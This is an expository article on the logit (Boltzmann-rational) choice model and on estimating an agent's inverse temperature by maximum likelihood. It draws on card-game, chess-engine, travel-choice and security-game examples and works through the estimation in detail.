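# Estimating an Agent's Rationality Temperature from Its Choices by Maximum Likelihood

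## The logit model of a noisily rational agent

People, animals and computer programs that pursue a goal do not always choose the best option. Economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers often describe such an agent by a single number, the inverse temperature β (beta), which measures how closely its choices follow the payoffs of its options. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best option. The reciprocal of β is the temperature T, a name from physics, where hot matter is more disordered than cold. An observer who knows what each option is worth to the agent can estimate β from a record of its choices. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the β that makes the recorded choices most probable.

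In each round of a card game, a player sees three cards, each bearing a long arithmetic problem, and has five seconds to pick one. The player receives that card's answer in dollars. The problems change every round, but one card's answer is always 3, another's is 2 and the third's is 0. An observer with a calculator knows these payoffs, but the player has only the five seconds to work them out. Over 100 rounds, the player picks the $3 card 70 times, the $2 card 26 times and the $0 card 4 times.

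This player wants the money but sometimes picks a worse card. The mistake that costs one dollar is more than six times as common as the mistake that costs three. A model in which the player chooses at random on a fixed share of rounds would not fit this pattern, because a player choosing at random takes the two worse cards equally often.

### The choice rule

The logit choice rule builds the lopsidedness in. If option i has payoff uᵢ, the agent picks it with probability

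P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The exponential turns each payoff into a positive weight, and the probability of an option is its share of the total weight. For the three cards at β = 1 per dollar, the weights are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which gives shares close to the player's record.

| β (per dollar) | T (dollars) | $3 card | $2 card | $0 card | Average winnings |
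|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | $1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | $2.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | $2.64 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.01% | $2.95 |

At β = 0 every weight equals 1, so all options are equally likely regardless of their value. As β grows without limit, the best option's weight becomes far larger than the combined weight of the others, and its probability approaches 1. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that if several options tie for best, they share the probability equally.

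Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the sum, and taking logarithms leaves the most useful form of the rule:

log [P(i) / P(j)] = β(uᵢ − uⱼ)

The log odds between two options equal β times the difference in their payoffs. At β = 1 per dollar, each extra dollar multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, as in the player's odds of 70 to 26. Adding ten dollars to every card would not change the odds, because they depend only on payoff differences.

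*Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (2020) lists softmax and multinomial logit as other names for the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, in which the frequency of a physical state depends on its energy and on the temperature. In the logit model, payoff replaces energy with the sign reversed, because agents choose high-payoff options more often, whereas physical states are more frequent when their energy is low.

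The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices, as a function of β. If the player takes the $3 card twice and then the $2 card, the likelihood is 0.037 at β = 0, 0.129 at β = 1 and 0.043 at β = 3, so β = 1 fits best of these three values. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product over rounds into a sum.

The log-likelihood of the logit rule is concave in β as long as the payoffs are fixed numbers. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Every local maximum of such a function is also a global maximum, so a search for the maximum cannot get stuck at a lower one.

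### Random errors

The idea of an agent that maximises something noisy comes from the psychology of the 1920s. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that one observer, faced with the same pair of stimuli on different occasions, gives different judgments. Thurstone supposed that each stimulus, such as a weight in the hand or a specimen of handwriting, sets off an inner response that fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The observer favours whichever stimulus has the higher response at that moment. Thurstone took the fluctuations to follow the normal distribution; strictly, he defined the psychological scale as the one on which they do. In the simplest version, known as Case V, every stimulus has the same spread σ, and with independent fluctuations the probability of choosing A over B is

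Φ[(u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the comparison involves two errors.

This is a random utility model, in which the agent maximises payoff plus a random term that the observer does not see. The spread of that term, σ, already acts as a temperature. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of choice models, reported that with normal errors the choice probabilities have no convenient closed form when there are more than two options, and that with more than four, the computation made the normal model impractical for routine fitting.

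In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead placed a condition directly on the choice probabilities, without assuming any inner process. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) restates this condition as a product rule. The probability of picking an option from a menu equals the probability of picking any member of a shortlist containing that option from the full menu, times the probability of picking the option from the shortlist alone. If no probability is zero, this means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

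The logit formula follows from Luce's axiom. Let w(a) be the odds of choosing a over a fixed reference option r. The odds of a against b are then w(a)/w(b) on every menu, and since the probabilities must add up to one, each option's probability is its w divided by the sum of w over the menu. Writing w(a) as exp[v(a)] gives the logit form. However, v is inferred only from the choices, and Luce's axiom does not tie it to dollars or any other payoff that an observer might compute. Interpreting β as a degree of rationality requires the further assumption that v = βu.

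For choices between two options, Luce's rule and Thurstone's Case V are hard to tell apart. If the errors in the card game have the spread that corresponds to β = 1, a player with normal errors prefers the $3 card to the $2 card 71% of the time, against 73% under the logit rule. With the $3 card against the $0 card, both figures are 95%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts how theorists then looked for the error distribution that would make the agreement exact. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found one that works for menus of any size. It now bears the name of the statistician Emil Gumbel, and the probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is

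exp[−exp(−x/T)]

where T sets the spread.

The step from Gumbel errors to the logit rule is short, and the following version adapts the proof that Yellott gives. The agent takes the option with the largest uᵢ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent Gumbel draws. Let Yᵢ = exp(−εᵢ/T). The probability that Yᵢ exceeds y works out at exp(−y), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random once a minute on average. The option with the largest uᵢ + εᵢ is also the option with the smallest Yᵢ/wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T), and dividing a waiting time by wᵢ is the same as making the alarm go off wᵢ times as often. The choice has become a race between alarms with different rates. The probability that alarm i goes off at time y, with all the others still silent, summed over every possible y, is

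∫ wᵢ exp(−wᵢy) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−wⱼy) dy = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

with the integral running from zero to infinity. That is the logit choice rule with β = 1/T.

So the temperature T measures the spread of the errors. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times T, based on the variance Bierlaire gives for this distribution. For a card player with β = 1 per dollar, the standard deviation of the error on each card is $1.28, and for a player with β = 3 it is 43 cents. For a given difference in payoff, a wider spread makes the agent choose the lower-paying option more often. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) makes the parallel with physics explicit, with the Gumbel scale corresponding to the temperature of a system.

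McFadden supplied the converse, so if the errors are independent and identically distributed, the random utility model yields Luce's formula exactly when they follow this distribution. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes McFadden's result as completing the analysis that Luce and Marley began. McFadden calls the distribution "Weibull", a name that statisticians now use for a different one, and Yellott calls it the double exponential.

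The converse, that logit probabilities imply Gumbel errors, also depends on the menus. Yellott showed that other, rather strange error distributions produce the same probabilities when an experiment offers only pairs, but that only the Gumbel distribution does when it offers triples as well. An observer who has seen an agent choose only from pairs therefore cannot infer Gumbel errors from a good logit fit or safely extend the fit to larger menus.

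There is a less technical reason to choose the Gumbel distribution. Yellott imagines a choice among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then the same choice with k identical copies of each. It would be odd if the extra copies changed the chance of choosing coffee. With Gumbel errors they do not, because the largest of k independent errors has the same distribution as a single error shifted up by T log k, and the shift is the same for every drink. Yellott proved that no other error distribution in this family of models guarantees this result.

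The meaning of β depends on what the random term represents. In much of economics it represents taste. The agent knows why the blue tin is more appealing today than the red one, but the observer does not. Such an agent never makes a mistake, and a low β measures how much the observer has left out. In Thurstone's psychology the term is an error of perception, and β measures the agent's precision. The second description better fits the card player, who is doing arithmetic against the clock, but the formula is the same either way, and it is impossible to tell from the choices alone which description is right. McFadden noted that one subject who draws a fresh set of values on every trial is formally the same as a series of subjects with different, fixed values who each choose once. A low β from the pooled choices of many people may therefore reflect disagreement among them rather than confusion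 in any of them.

### Limited processing

Another derivation does without random errors. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that starts from default choice probabilities p₀ and pays a price for moving away from them. They assume that the cost of a change depends only on its probability, that costs add up over successive steps, and that less probable changes cost more. The cost must then be proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. Such an agent chooses its probabilities P to maximise

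Σᵢ P(i)uᵢ − (1/β) Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i)/p₀(i)]

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the relative entropy between P and the default, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so uᵢ − (1/β) log [P(i)/p₀(i)] must have the same value for every option. Rearranging shows that P(i) is proportional to p₀(i)exp(βuᵢ). If the default is uniform, p₀ cancels, leaving the logit choice rule.

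In the card game with β = 1 per dollar, one natural unit of information costs the player $1. Picking blindly costs nothing and earns an average of $1.67 a round. Always picking the $3 card takes log 3, or about 1.10, units of information, which leaves $1.90. The logit probabilities earn an average of $2.635 at a cost of $0.385, for a net $2.25, and no other probabilities do better. On this account β is the reciprocal of the price of information, so a low β means that thinking is expensive for the agent compared with what is at stake.

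An obvious objection is that an agent too limited to find the best card could hardly solve this harder problem. Ortega and Braun agree, but reply that the agent does not have to solve it. The agent searches at random until its time or energy runs out and keeps the best option it has found, and the formula is an observer's description of the result. Their example is an urn of numbered balls, from which the agent draws repeatedly while remembering the highest number. More draws bring the choice closer to the maximum, but each one helps less than the last. With ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best point to stop is after about 35 draws. They also prove that, for suitable payoffs and defaults, the exponential formula comes very close to the distribution of the best of β draws when β is a large whole number. The inverse temperature β is then a measure of how much the agent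 has searched.

When β is zero, Ortega and Braun's agent chooses according to its default, p₀, which may be a habit and need not look random. A commuter who takes the same train every day without checking the timetable has a β of zero in this model, but an observer who assumed a uniform default might report a high β if the usual train is the fastest. Computer scientists who model human planning mostly assume a uniform default. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on inferring people's goals from their actions, call agents that follow the logit rule "Boltzmann-rational". They cite Ortega and Braun for the interpretation that the agent starts out indifferent and has limited energy, set by β, for finding out which actions are good.

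Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues tie the processing limit to something that an experimenter can control, the time allowed for a decision. They suppose that Luce's axioms hold at every deadline t, which gives a separate set of values v for each. They then add an axiom called Consistency. If a person with five seconds to decide chooses a over b more reliably than c over d, the same must hold when the person has ten seconds. Together with a continuity condition, this forces the values at different deadlines to be copies of one another on different scales, so that

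v(a) at deadline t = u(a)/λ(t)

with a single utility function u and a noise parameter λ(t), which is the temperature. The result fills part of the gap that Luce left, because it gives a condition on observable choices under which one set of values and one changing temperature account for everything. The u in this theorem still comes out of the choices, however. Whether it matches the payoffs that an observer has computed is a separate matter.

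The same authors describe a process in the brain that could generate such choices. The agent holds one option in mind as the incumbent and compares it with a rival. Two groups of neurons, one for each option, fire at noisy rates that reflect the options' values, and the difference between the rates accumulates until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The winner becomes the incumbent and is compared with another rival. This repeats until the deadline, when the agent takes the current incumbent.

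In a single comparison of this kind, the log odds that a beats b equal the threshold times the difference in mean firing rates. This is the logit rule for two options, with the threshold as β. Over a long run of comparisons, the agent moves from a to b as often as from b to a. If it is as likely to consider b when a is its current option as to consider a when b is, the same odds hold across the whole menu, and the result approximates the logit rule. Time pressure lowers the threshold, which makes each comparison faster and less accurate. On this account, β reflects how much evidence the agent waits for before it decides.

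*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) adds its own axiomatic derivation and treats the agreement of these separate arguments as evidence that the form is structurally important. It also counts a related result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who derived the logit form from the cost of acquiring information about an unknown state of the world. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of derivations suggests, because several of them rely on much the same assumption. Luce assumes outright that the odds between two options do not depend on the other available options. Independent errors bring in much the same assumption, and so does a relative entropy with a uniform default, which treats every option as distinct, however similar two of them are. If the assumption fails for some agent, these derivations fail together.

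### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

The shared assumption is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Under the logit rule, the odds between two options depend only on their payoffs and β, so adding or removing a third option does not change those odds.

The logit rule gives too much probability to a pair of options that the agent regards as similar, an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. McFadden illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles. Offered a pony or a bicycle, people on average choose each half the time. When a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour, those who wanted the pony still want it, so the pony keeps its half and the bicycles get a quarter each. The logit rule cannot produce these shares. Under the rule, options chosen equally often in pairs have equal payoffs, so each of the three would be chosen a third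 of the time at every value of β.

The problem comes from assuming that errors are independent. Someone who likes animals better than machines values both bicycles less, so the two errors are correlated. Going back to Thurstone's normal distribution does not help if the errors stay independent. McFadden argues that no formula based only on each option's average value can avoid the problem, because the averages don't contain information about which options are similar.

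Remedies exist, but they make the observer's task harder. Correlated normal errors can represent the similarity between the bicycles, but the choice probabilities then have no closed formula. Nested logit models sort similar options into groups before comparing them. Ortega and Braun observe that a change of menu may also change the agent's default probabilities, and a default of one half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle does reproduce McFadden's figures. The observer then has to know the default in advance or estimate it along with β.

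The logit rule obeys the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives in the sense that Luce and McFadden use, and the objection to the rule is that people do not. The terminology can mislead because Cundy and Filan write that Boltzmann rationality violates the principle.

Duplicate options can bias an estimate of β. If the dealer in the card game adds a second copy of the $2 card, with the same arithmetic on it, the logit rule at β = 1 gives the $3 card 56% of the choices, down from 70.5%. But a player who notices that the two cards are identical has no reason to change, and still takes the $3 card 70.5% of the time and one of the $2 cards 25.9% of the time. An observer who counts four separate options and fits the logit rule to a long record of such play will find a β of about 1.37. The estimate has risen by more than a third because of how the observer counted the cards, although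 the player is no better at arithmetic than before.

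## Fixing the options, the payoffs and their units

The duplicate card raised the estimate of β although the player had not changed. A wrong payoff or a switch from dollars to cents can also change the estimate. Before fitting β, the observer has to settle which options the agent was choosing among, what each was worth to the agent, and in what unit.

### What choices can reveal

In the logit choice rule, β and the payoffs appear only as a product, so multiplying every payoff by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose the three cards pay $6, $4 and $0 instead of $3, $2 and $0. A player with β = 0.5 per dollar picks each new card with the same probability as a player with β = 1 per dollar picks the corresponding original card, because βu is 3, 2 and 0 in both cases. More data cannot distinguish the two cases, so β is identified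 only if the observer knows the payoffs on a fixed scale from some source other than the choices.

Adding a constant to every payoff in a decision, like the extra ten dollars on every card, also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* gives both results for any distribution of errors. The option with the highest total of payoff plus error still has the highest total when the same amount is added to every total, or when every total is multiplied by the same positive number.

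Adding a constant to every payoff in a decision doesn't change the choice probabilities, and the constant can differ between decisions, so the observer needs only the payoff differences within each decision. The scale must be the same in every decision. If a record lists some rounds in dollars and others in cents without marking which is which, no single β applies to all of them.

Because βu must be a pure number, β has a unit. An estimate of 0.83 per dollar means that each extra dollar an option pays multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.3. With payoffs in cents, the same estimate is 0.0083. Readers can't judge how well the agent chooses from "β = 0.83" without knowing the unit, and they can compare two estimates only after converting them to the same unit.

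Changing the unit of payoff only rescales β, but an estimate of β made at one level of stakes may not hold at another. If an experimenter multiplies every prize by ten and the player chooses exactly as before, β per dollar falls to a tenth. If β per dollar stayed constant, the player would choose the highest-paying option more often at the higher stakes.

Software can change the payoff unit without the user noticing. Large payoffs can make the exponentials overflow, so programs often rescale all inputs to a range such as zero to one. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, points out that this doesn't harm predictions but changes the estimated coefficients. If the program divides every card's payoff by 3, the fitted β is three times the value per dollar, and dividing it by 3 recovers the original. Rescaling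 each decision by its own range is more serious because it changes the model of the agent, turning a one-cent gap and a thousand-dollar gap into the same number.

### Where the payoffs come from

The simplest way to set payoffs in an experiment is to pay the participants. The experimenter chooses the amounts, the participants know them, and β is measured per dollar. But the participants may care about things besides money, such as fairness or the effort of deciding. Using dollars as payoffs in the logit rule also assumes that the tenth dollar is worth as much to a participant as the first.

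Some games are small enough for a computer to solve completely. In a chess endgame with few pieces, every legal move leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly afterwards. These values are exact but coarse. A move that gives checkmate at once has the same value as one that wins after fifty more moves. The values also don't account for a human opponent's weaknesses, so a move that sets a trap may be rated no higher than one that doesn't.

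In a task with many steps, such as solving a maze, the observer can compute optimal action values. The value of an action is the total reward that follows if the agent takes it now and acts optimally from then on. This works for any task that the observer can specify and solve, but it requires assumptions about the agent's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most work on inferring goals from behaviour assumes a constant discount rate and indifference to risk. Research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and often do care about risk. If the observer gets the discounting wrong, the payoffs will be wrong even if the maze is specified correctly.

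### Chess engines

Chess is too large to solve, but chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human and give every legal move a value in hundredths of a pawn. Millions of recorded games supply the choices. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used such values to measure players' skill by the quality of their moves, not by who won.

The sample consisted of games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, at levels from 1600 to 2700 and from three periods between 1976 and 2009. The chess engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, which took six to eight processor hours per game. By one cited estimate, Rybka at this setting would have rated about 2650 to 2700, so the strongest players in the sample were about as good as the engine evaluating their moves.

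Players made larger errors, measured in pawns, when one side was already ahead, so a pawn is not a constant unit. Regan and Haworth corrected for this with a logarithmic scale, on which a one-pawn mistake counts as 0.69 in a level position, 0.41 if the player was two pawns ahead, and 0.29 if the player was two pawns behind. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, later found that computers playing each other also made larger errors when one side was ahead, though the effect was much weaker.

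Their choice model resembles the logit rule but departs from it in two places. If δ is the scaled loss from a move compared with the best one, the move gets a weight

y = exp[−(δ/s)ᶜ]

where s, which they call sensitivity, acts much like a temperature, and c, which they call consistency, governs how strongly large mistakes put the player off. With c = 1, and with each probability equal to the move's share of the total weight, this would be the logit rule with β = 1/s. The fitted values of c were about one half, however, and Regan and Haworth convert weights into probabilities in another way. They raise the best move's probability p₀ to the power 1/y.

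Suppose the best move has one alternative, with a weight of one half. The logit rule gives the two moves probabilities of 67% and 33%. Under the power rule, the second probability is the square of the first, which gives 62% and 38%. With a second alternative of the same weight, both rules give 50%, 25% and 25%. The odds between the best move and the original alternative stay at 2 under the logit rule but rise from 1.6 to 2 under the power rule, so the power rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

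Regan and Haworth also tried maximum likelihood but gave it up because the fitted model was badly wrong about both the average error and how often players found the best move. They fitted the model for calibration instead. For each position, they laid the moves end to end along a line from 0 to 1, best move first, giving each a length equal to its predicted probability. If the model is right, the move played should fall in the first 30% of the line in 30% of positions, and likewise for every other percentage. They chose the s and c that brought the observed frequencies closest to these percentages.

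In the most recent games, the fitted s rose from 0.080 for players rated 2700 to 0.168 for those rated 1600, with one small dip at 1800. For players rated 2500, it was 0.091, 0.092 and 0.093 in the three periods, so they concluded that chess ratings had not inflated.

Regan returned to the plain logit rule in *London Calling* (2018), using 10,289 positions from a tournament of 1883 and a stronger engine, Stockfish 7. With a single β set to match how often the players chose the engine's top move, the model predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns per move, but the actual loss was 0.270. It also predicted that players would choose the second-best move 13.8% of the time, when they chose it 16.9% of the time. Adding the exponent c corrected the average loss but lowered the prediction for the second-best move to 10.9%. The power rule predicted 17.4% for that move, much closer to the actual rate,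 but it predicted about twice as many of the worst blunders as the players made.

Regan tried several ways of turning engine values into payoffs and blames the logit form itself, but the payoffs may also be partly at fault. When an engine rates two moves as equal, players choose the first on its list more often, and no model based only on those values can explain this. In Regan's course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the second of two tied moves gets about 0.6 times the probability of the first. Regan connects the gap to the moves' values earlier in the search, when the engine had looked only a few moves ahead. Players seem to respond to those earlier values as well as to the final ones.

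Engine values also leave out how hard a position is. In a demonstration from the same notes, players rated under 2000 performed below an 1100 level on moves they had thought about for at least five minutes, and above a 2800 level on moves they made within eight seconds. Players presumably think longer in harder positions, so the estimate depends heavily on which decisions the observer includes.

The University at Buffalo notes give the unit of a logit β in chess as "inverse centipawns", where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. A centipawn is less well defined than a dollar. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) explains that each engine has its own scale, and that even human authorities disagree on whether a queen is worth nine pawns or ten. Converting values into expected points, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half, gives a more meaningful unit, but the conversion depends on the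 players' ratings. A β fitted with one engine's values is not comparable with a β fitted with another's.

### When the payoffs are unknown

Economists who study travel or shopping rarely know what an option is worth to the person choosing it. They know its features, such as a train's fare and journey time, and model the payoff as a weighted sum of them. Bierlaire shows that the data then identify only the product of the scale and each weight. Economists usually set the scale to 1, which fixes the spread of the errors, and estimate the weights.

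Suppose one commuter's fitted weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per franc, and another's are −0.2 and −1. The second commuter may care twice as much about both time and money, or may care as much as the first and choose with half the noise. The second commuter's choice probabilities are the same in either case. The ratio of the time weight to the money weight does not depend on the scale, and for both commuters it is 0.2, so each would pay 0.2 francs to save a minute.

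Another solution is to fix the weight on cost at −1, as Bierlaire (2025) does in *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*. Payoffs are then in Swiss francs, and the scale is estimated. The two commuters would have β = 0.5 and β = 1 per franc. In a version of this example with two groups of travellers, Bierlaire's software Biogeme estimated scales of about 0.36 and 1.49. The second group can be called about four times as consistent only if a franc matters equally to both groups. If the second group is poorer and feels each franc more, its scale will be higher even if its choices are just as noisy.

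*The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) gives the standard way to compare scale between two data sets. The analyst fits each data set separately, then fits both together with the same weights and one free number that multiplies all the weights in the second set. If the joint fit is not significantly worse, the two groups may share the same tastes, up to scale. The analyst tests whether the multiplier differs from 1 only in that case. For the two commuters the multiplier would be 2. The procedure estimates the ratio of the two βs but not the value of either, and the ratio measures noise only if we assume the underlying weights are equal.

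In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt used data from two experiments to show that reported parameters change with arbitrary choices of normalisation, and they cite published papers that misinterpret such parameters. More elaborate models let both tastes and noise vary from person to person, but Davis and colleagues cite a warning from Stephane Hess and John Rose that even these models may fail to separate the two.

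### Using payments to find β

If the observer can pay the agent, β becomes identifiable even when the agent's other payoffs are unknown. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers an electricity grid operator that wants households to shift their heating or laundry to other hours. The operator needs to know what this costs each household, but households find such costs hard to state, so it asks them to choose between pairs of schedules. It then pays them under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment rule designed to make answering honestly their best strategy.

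The main analysis sets β to 1. In an appendix, Landolt and colleagues drop that assumption. Choices between schedules with equal payments reveal only β times the household's costs, as with the commuters. The operator therefore adds a second set of questions, in which the two schedules are identical and only the payments differ. The costs cancel, and the probability of choosing the first offer is

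1 / [1 + exp(−βΔp)]

where Δp is the difference in payment. Everything here is known except β, which the operator estimates by maximum likelihood. Dividing the scaled costs by β̂ then gives the costs in money.

If a household takes the offer with the extra dollar 70 times out of 100, β̂ is log(70/30), or about 0.85 per dollar. If the first set of questions gave a scaled cost of 1.7 for delaying the laundry by an hour, the delay costs the household about $2.

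This works because the model assumes that the household's payoff is the payment minus the cost. The weight on money is therefore 1, which sets the scale that ordinary choice data lack. The method also requires the household's choices to be as noisy about money as they are about laundry. Few people offered the same schedule for $2 or $3 would take the $2, so in practice β̂ might be enormous, which would make the estimated cost of the delay close to zero. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of schedules would work in principle, and using two different schedules would make the second set of questions more like the choices that the operator wants to understand.

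### Errors in the set-up

An observer who has the unit right can still be wrong about which options the agent considered or which costs it faced. The table below shows examples from the card game. In each, the player's true β is 1 per dollar, and the observer fits the logit rule to a long record of choices, assuming three visible cards worth $3, $2 and $0.

| What the observer missed | $3 card | $2 card | $0 card | β̂ (per dollar) |
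|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 1.00 |
| The player never saw the $0 card | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 1.26 |
| The player never saw the $3 card | 0% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.06 |
| Taking the $3 card costs 50 cents of effort | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 0.74 |
| Taking the $2 card costs 50 cents of effort | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% | 1.19 |
| One card, at random each round, costs $2 of effort | 62.7% | 32.6% | 4.7% | 0.80 |

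If the player never saw the worst card, the observer wrongly credits them with avoiding it, and β̂ rises by a quarter. The error is much larger if the player never saw the best card. The player chooses sensibly between the two remaining cards, but looks almost completely random to an observer who thinks $3 was on offer every time. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors in the option list can also cause attempts to infer an agent's goals to fail, sometimes catastrophically.

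An observer who doubts that the player saw the $0 card can leave it off the list and discard any rounds in which the player took it. The remaining rounds still give β̂ = 1 under independence from irrelevant alternatives, but the sample is smaller and the estimate relies more heavily on that assumption.

Leaving a drawback such as effort out of the payoffs can move the temperature estimate either way. If the best card takes effort to pick up, the player takes it less often and seems noisier. If the second-best card is the one that takes effort, the player seems more precise. Equal effort on every card cancels out and doesn't change the estimate. The same applies to a language model that responds to something missing from the auditor's payoff table.

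In the last row of the table, the effort varies from card to card independently of the cards' dollar values, so it looks like extra noise to the observer. O'Reilly's *Unobserved Heterogeneity*, part of a textbook on logistic regression, gives the general rule that a fitted coefficient equals the underlying weight divided by the spread of the errors, which include every omitted variable that is independent of the measured ones. This player's β̂ is a fifth below 1 because the observer did not record how much effort each card took. Recording the effort would return β̂ to 1 without any improvement in the player's arithmetic.

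## Writing the likelihood and solving for the inverse temperature

Once the observer has settled the options, the payoffs and their unit, the probability of the whole record depends on a single unknown, β. Suppose the agent makes N decisions, and the options may change from one decision to the next. Write uₜⱼ for the payoff of option j in decision t, and cₜ for the payoff of the option that the agent took. The logit choice rule gives that option the probability exp(βcₜ) / Σⱼ exp(βuₜⱼ). If the errors in different decisions are independent, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is

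log L(β) = β Σₜ cₜ − Σₜ log Σⱼ exp(βuₜⱼ)

The first term is β times the agent's total payoff. The second term depends on the options available but not on which ones the agent chose.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, applied this formula to an online game modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. Three of the game's eight gates have guards behind them. The player sees each gate's reward, penalty and probability of a guard, then opens one gate. A gate with a reward of 8 points, a penalty of 3 and a 59% chance of a guard is worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average. Eighty people each played 35 versions of the game, with different payoffs or guard probabilities. The sum of the log-likelihoods for the 35 versions is a function of β, and it was highest at β = 0.55 per point. One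 extra point of expected payoff therefore multiplied the odds of choosing a gate by about 1.7.

The formula also covers an agent whose temperature changes on a known schedule. In *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2016) consider a temperature that falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t counts the decisions so far. The observer multiplies the payoffs in decision t by log t and then estimates the remaining constant as if it were β.

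### Matching the total payoff

To find the maximum, the observer differentiates the log-likelihood. The derivative of log Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ) is Σⱼ uⱼ exp(βuⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ), which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their choice probabilities. In other words, it is the payoff that the model expects from that decision. The score is therefore

S(β) = Σₜ cₜ − Σₜ Σⱼ Pₜ(j) uₜⱼ

where Pₜ(j) is the model's probability of option j in decision t. At β̂ the score is zero, so the total payoff that the agent obtained equals the total that the model expects. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, gives the general version for models with several weights, in which every attribute of the chosen options, such as price or journey time, must have the same average in the data as in the model.

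Machine-learning engineers solve the same equation when they correct an overconfident classifier, a program that assigns labels to images or text. The classifier's raw scores for the labels replace the payoffs, and the correct label replaces the agent's choice. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes this procedure, known as temperature scaling, and traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities were too extreme.

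### A worked example

An agent faces options worth 2, 1 and 0 a hundred times. It takes the best option 60 times, the middle one 30 times and the worst one 10 times, which gives a total of 150 and a mean of 1.5 per decision. With x = exp(β), the weights of the three options are x², x and 1, and the score is zero when

(2x² + x) / (x² + x + 1) = 1.5

Multiplying out gives x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive root is x = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.303, so β̂ = log 2.303 = 0.834 and the temperature T is 1.20 payoff units. The standard error of β̂, derived later, is about 0.14.

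| β | Log-likelihood | Total payoff expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −109.86 | 100.0 | +50.0 |
| 0.5 | −93.03 | 132.0 | +18.0 |
| 0.834 | −90.12 | 150.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −90.76 | 157.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −114.29 | 185.1 | −35.1 |

The fitted probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, against observed shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model puts slightly too much probability on the best and worst options and too little on the middle one. The errors on the best and worst options are equal because the three payoffs are evenly spaced and the fitted model must match the observed mean payoff.

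The payoffs of the chosen options enter the log-likelihood only through their sum. An agent that took the three options 75, 0 and 25 times would also have a total of 150, and so would one that took them 50, 50 and 0 times. All three records have the same log-likelihood at every β. The order of the choices doesn't affect the estimate either, so an agent that chose badly at first and well later gets the same β̂ as one with the same total that was equally noisy throughout. The total is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the observer knows the total and the menus, the rest of the record adds no information about β, though it can still show that the logit rule is wrong.

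Individual pairs of options would give different estimates of β. The odds of 60 to 30 between the top two options imply β = log 2, or 0.69, while the odds of 30 to 10 between the bottom two imply β = log 3, or 1.10. The maximum likelihood estimate lies between these two values.

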